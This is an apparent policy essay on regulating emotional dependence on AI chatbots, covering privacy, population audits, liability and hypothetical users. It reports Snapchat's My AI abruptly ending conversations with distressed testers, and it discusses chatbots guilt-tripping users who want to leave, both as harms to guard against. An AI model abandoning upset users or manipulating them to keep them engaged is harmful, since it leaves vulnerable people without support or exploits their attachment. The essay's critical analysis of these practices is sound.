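Monitoring conversations intrudes on users' privacy even if only software reads them. Ifländer and colleagues warn that emotion detection can violate privacy and lead people to police their own feelings. They also point to evidence that such systems misread some demographic groups more than others, so a detector that is accurate on average could still produce most of its false alarms for the same groups.

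One reply is that providers already process these conversations for their own benefit. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC found that Snapchat's privacy policy allows the company to use conversations with its chatbot, My AI, to improve its models and target adverts. It would be strange to allow these uses and forbid a safety check. But a legal duty to detect dependence would create a new, very sensitive label for each flagged user, which hackers could steal or a court could order the company to hand over.

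Audits of whole populations are a better answer, because errors that ruin individual alerts matter less in a total. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 7.7% of conversations. An auditor who knew its error rates could subtract the expected false alarms and recover the true figure:

(7.7% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 3%

No one would have to receive an alert or appear on a list. The method works less well for dependence. If the detector's false alarm rate were 4.9% rather than the assumed 5%, the auditor would estimate that about 0.04% of users were dependent when the true figure was 0.15%. Auditors would therefore also need surveys.

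OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have already shown that observed use can be measured at scale. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* reports that they ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that the software looked for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names, and that the team compared its results with survey answers from 4,076 users. OpenAI cooperated with that analysis. A law could require a similar one every year, with an outside auditor choosing the questions.

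### Companies may prefer not to know

If a provider's duty begins only when it discovers that a user is dependent, the provider has a reason not to look for dependence. Gennari and Palmieri see this problem in SB 243, which may discourage companies from checking users' ages because its strongest protections apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor.

Lawsuits add to the incentive. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A company that monitors its users closely will find it harder to argue that it could not have known what a user planned.

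Companies have also left such questions unstudied when the law gave them no reason to. According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never examined its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT. It later published the 0.15% estimate, though apparently no law required it to.

The best remedy is to require providers to look for problems even when they don't suspect any. A regulator could do this by making the annual audit mandatory and penalising any provider that fails to carry one out. Outside researchers should also have access to the data so that they can find problems too. The EU's Digital Services Act will give vetted researchers access to ChatGPT's data, but possibly only for its search service. Goutbeek would also let clinicians study patients' use of ordinary chatbots without first treating the chatbot as a medical device.

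### Could people lose support that helps them?

A company with a costly duty towards distressed users may make its chatbot stop talking to them. When the testers from the law clinic and BEUC brought up violent or distressing situations, Snapchat's My AI pointed them to outside help but sometimes ended the conversation abruptly, however upset the user seemed. Ending the conversation may protect Snap from liability, but it could leave a frightened teenager with no one to talk to.

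Support from chatbots can be valuable. Goutbeek cites controlled clinical studies in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with being on a waiting list. Those chatbots were built for treatment, so the results do not carry over directly to ChatGPT, though many people who confide in a general assistant are also on a waiting list.

Legislators can reduce this danger by regulating how assistants give support, not whether it is available. For example, they could ban assistants from guilt-tripping users who want to leave, or from claiming to understand users better than their friends do. These bans would take nothing useful from anyone, and they could apply to every user from the first conversation, so providers wouldn't need to work out who is dependent. Design duties do less to prevent dependence on an assistant that is merely patient and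 always available, which may be the more common case.

### Can a provider foresee its duties?

A company can usually work out before launch whether its system falls under the AI Act's high-risk list. Under a test based on observed use, its duties could change after launch, for example if a thousand users began confiding in a spreadsheet assistant. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) criticises chatbot bills for "nebulous definitions of 'harm'" and for treating heavy use as addiction. Ambrose would prefer clear definitions with exemptions, parental controls and more research.

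The criticism applies well to Goutbeek's duty of care, which has no threshold, and to the five signs that Gennari and Palmieri propose. Legislators could answer much of it by setting numerical thresholds and deadlines. For example, a provider might acquire extra duties six months after an audit found that more than 2% of its users regularly sought emotional support. The 2% threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, like the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, but a company could plan for it. Basic design rules would apply from launch, so users would have some protection before the extra duties began.

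### Product liability as an alternative

Product liability law lets an injured person sue over a defective product, whatever risk tier a regulator has put it in. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

In a California design-defect claim, the claimant must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing an injury. The claimant can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Alternatively, the court can weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and the company must then justify the design. A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks the company knew of or could have known of, and a negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

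Product liability extends to reasonably foreseeable use, so it covers the gap between intended and actual use that causes so many problems under the AI Act. OpenAI could hardly argue that people's use of ChatGPT as a confidant was unforeseeable, even if it never intended that use.

#### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies only to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. In May 2025 the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product claims against Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is hard to apply to emotional reliance. Never checking users' ages is a fairly obvious design defect, but a chatbot message such as "I'm still here for you", sent every night, might count as either a design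 defect or expression.

In *K.G.M.*, a California case about social media, the plaintiffs succeeded on negligence, but their product claims never reached the jury because the court decided that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Other California courts have ruled differently on this question. *K.G.M.* did not concern chatbots, but it shows why plaintiffs who sue OpenAI also plead negligence, which does not require ChatGPT to be a product.

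The coordinated cases in San Francisco include deaths, but one adult, Paul Hebert, has also sued over psychological harm alone. Tech Observer reports that Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, alleges that ChatGPT harmed him over several months in 2025 and that OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide. His claim is closer to ordinary emotional reliance than most of the others, although someone who only saw less of their friends would have a much weaker claim.

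The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. Loneliness would not qualify on its own, but depression could. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that the Product Liability Directive leaves out psychological harm, but that describes the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces. They also want lighter burdens of proof and stronger collective claims, which would still help people who cannot afford to sue alone.

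#### Compensation after the harm

The main weakness of product liability is that courts act only after someone has been hurt. The claimant must then prove that the chatbot contributed to the injury, which is especially difficult for a person who was already lonely or ill. A small loss of human contact for each of a million users might never produce a viable claim.

The threat of damages can make companies more careful before anyone is hurt, and lawsuits can force them to hand over internal documents that a regulator has never seen. Courts examine one person's history in detail, with evidence from family and doctors, so they do not need a detector with 95% accuracy. Liability is therefore better suited to rare and severe harm, and audits to small effects spread across many people.

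### What would change for A, B and C

Under the proposals by Shi and colleagues, A would see a notice when A went from complaining about a colleague to seeking comfort. With a memory cap, the assistant might not remember the complaint the next evening. A might well keep confiding in it despite both measures. The annual audits could show whether people like A generally lose touch with friends, but not whether A has. A would have little chance in court unless the isolation led to an illness.

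B, the 16-year-old, would benefit from the same measures, and B's parents could compare safety ratings before choosing an assistant. A provider under Goutbeek's duty of care would also have to monitor outcomes and direct B to professional help when appropriate. If the provider did this by watching B's conversations closely, B might reasonably stop confiding in the assistant.

A notice that the conversation has become emotional would be pointless for C, who bought the companion for emotional conversation. Goutbeek's ban on guilt-tripping would help more, as would a plan for what happens to the companion if the small firm closes. C could sue the firm over a serious injury, but would recover little if the firm had no insurance or money.
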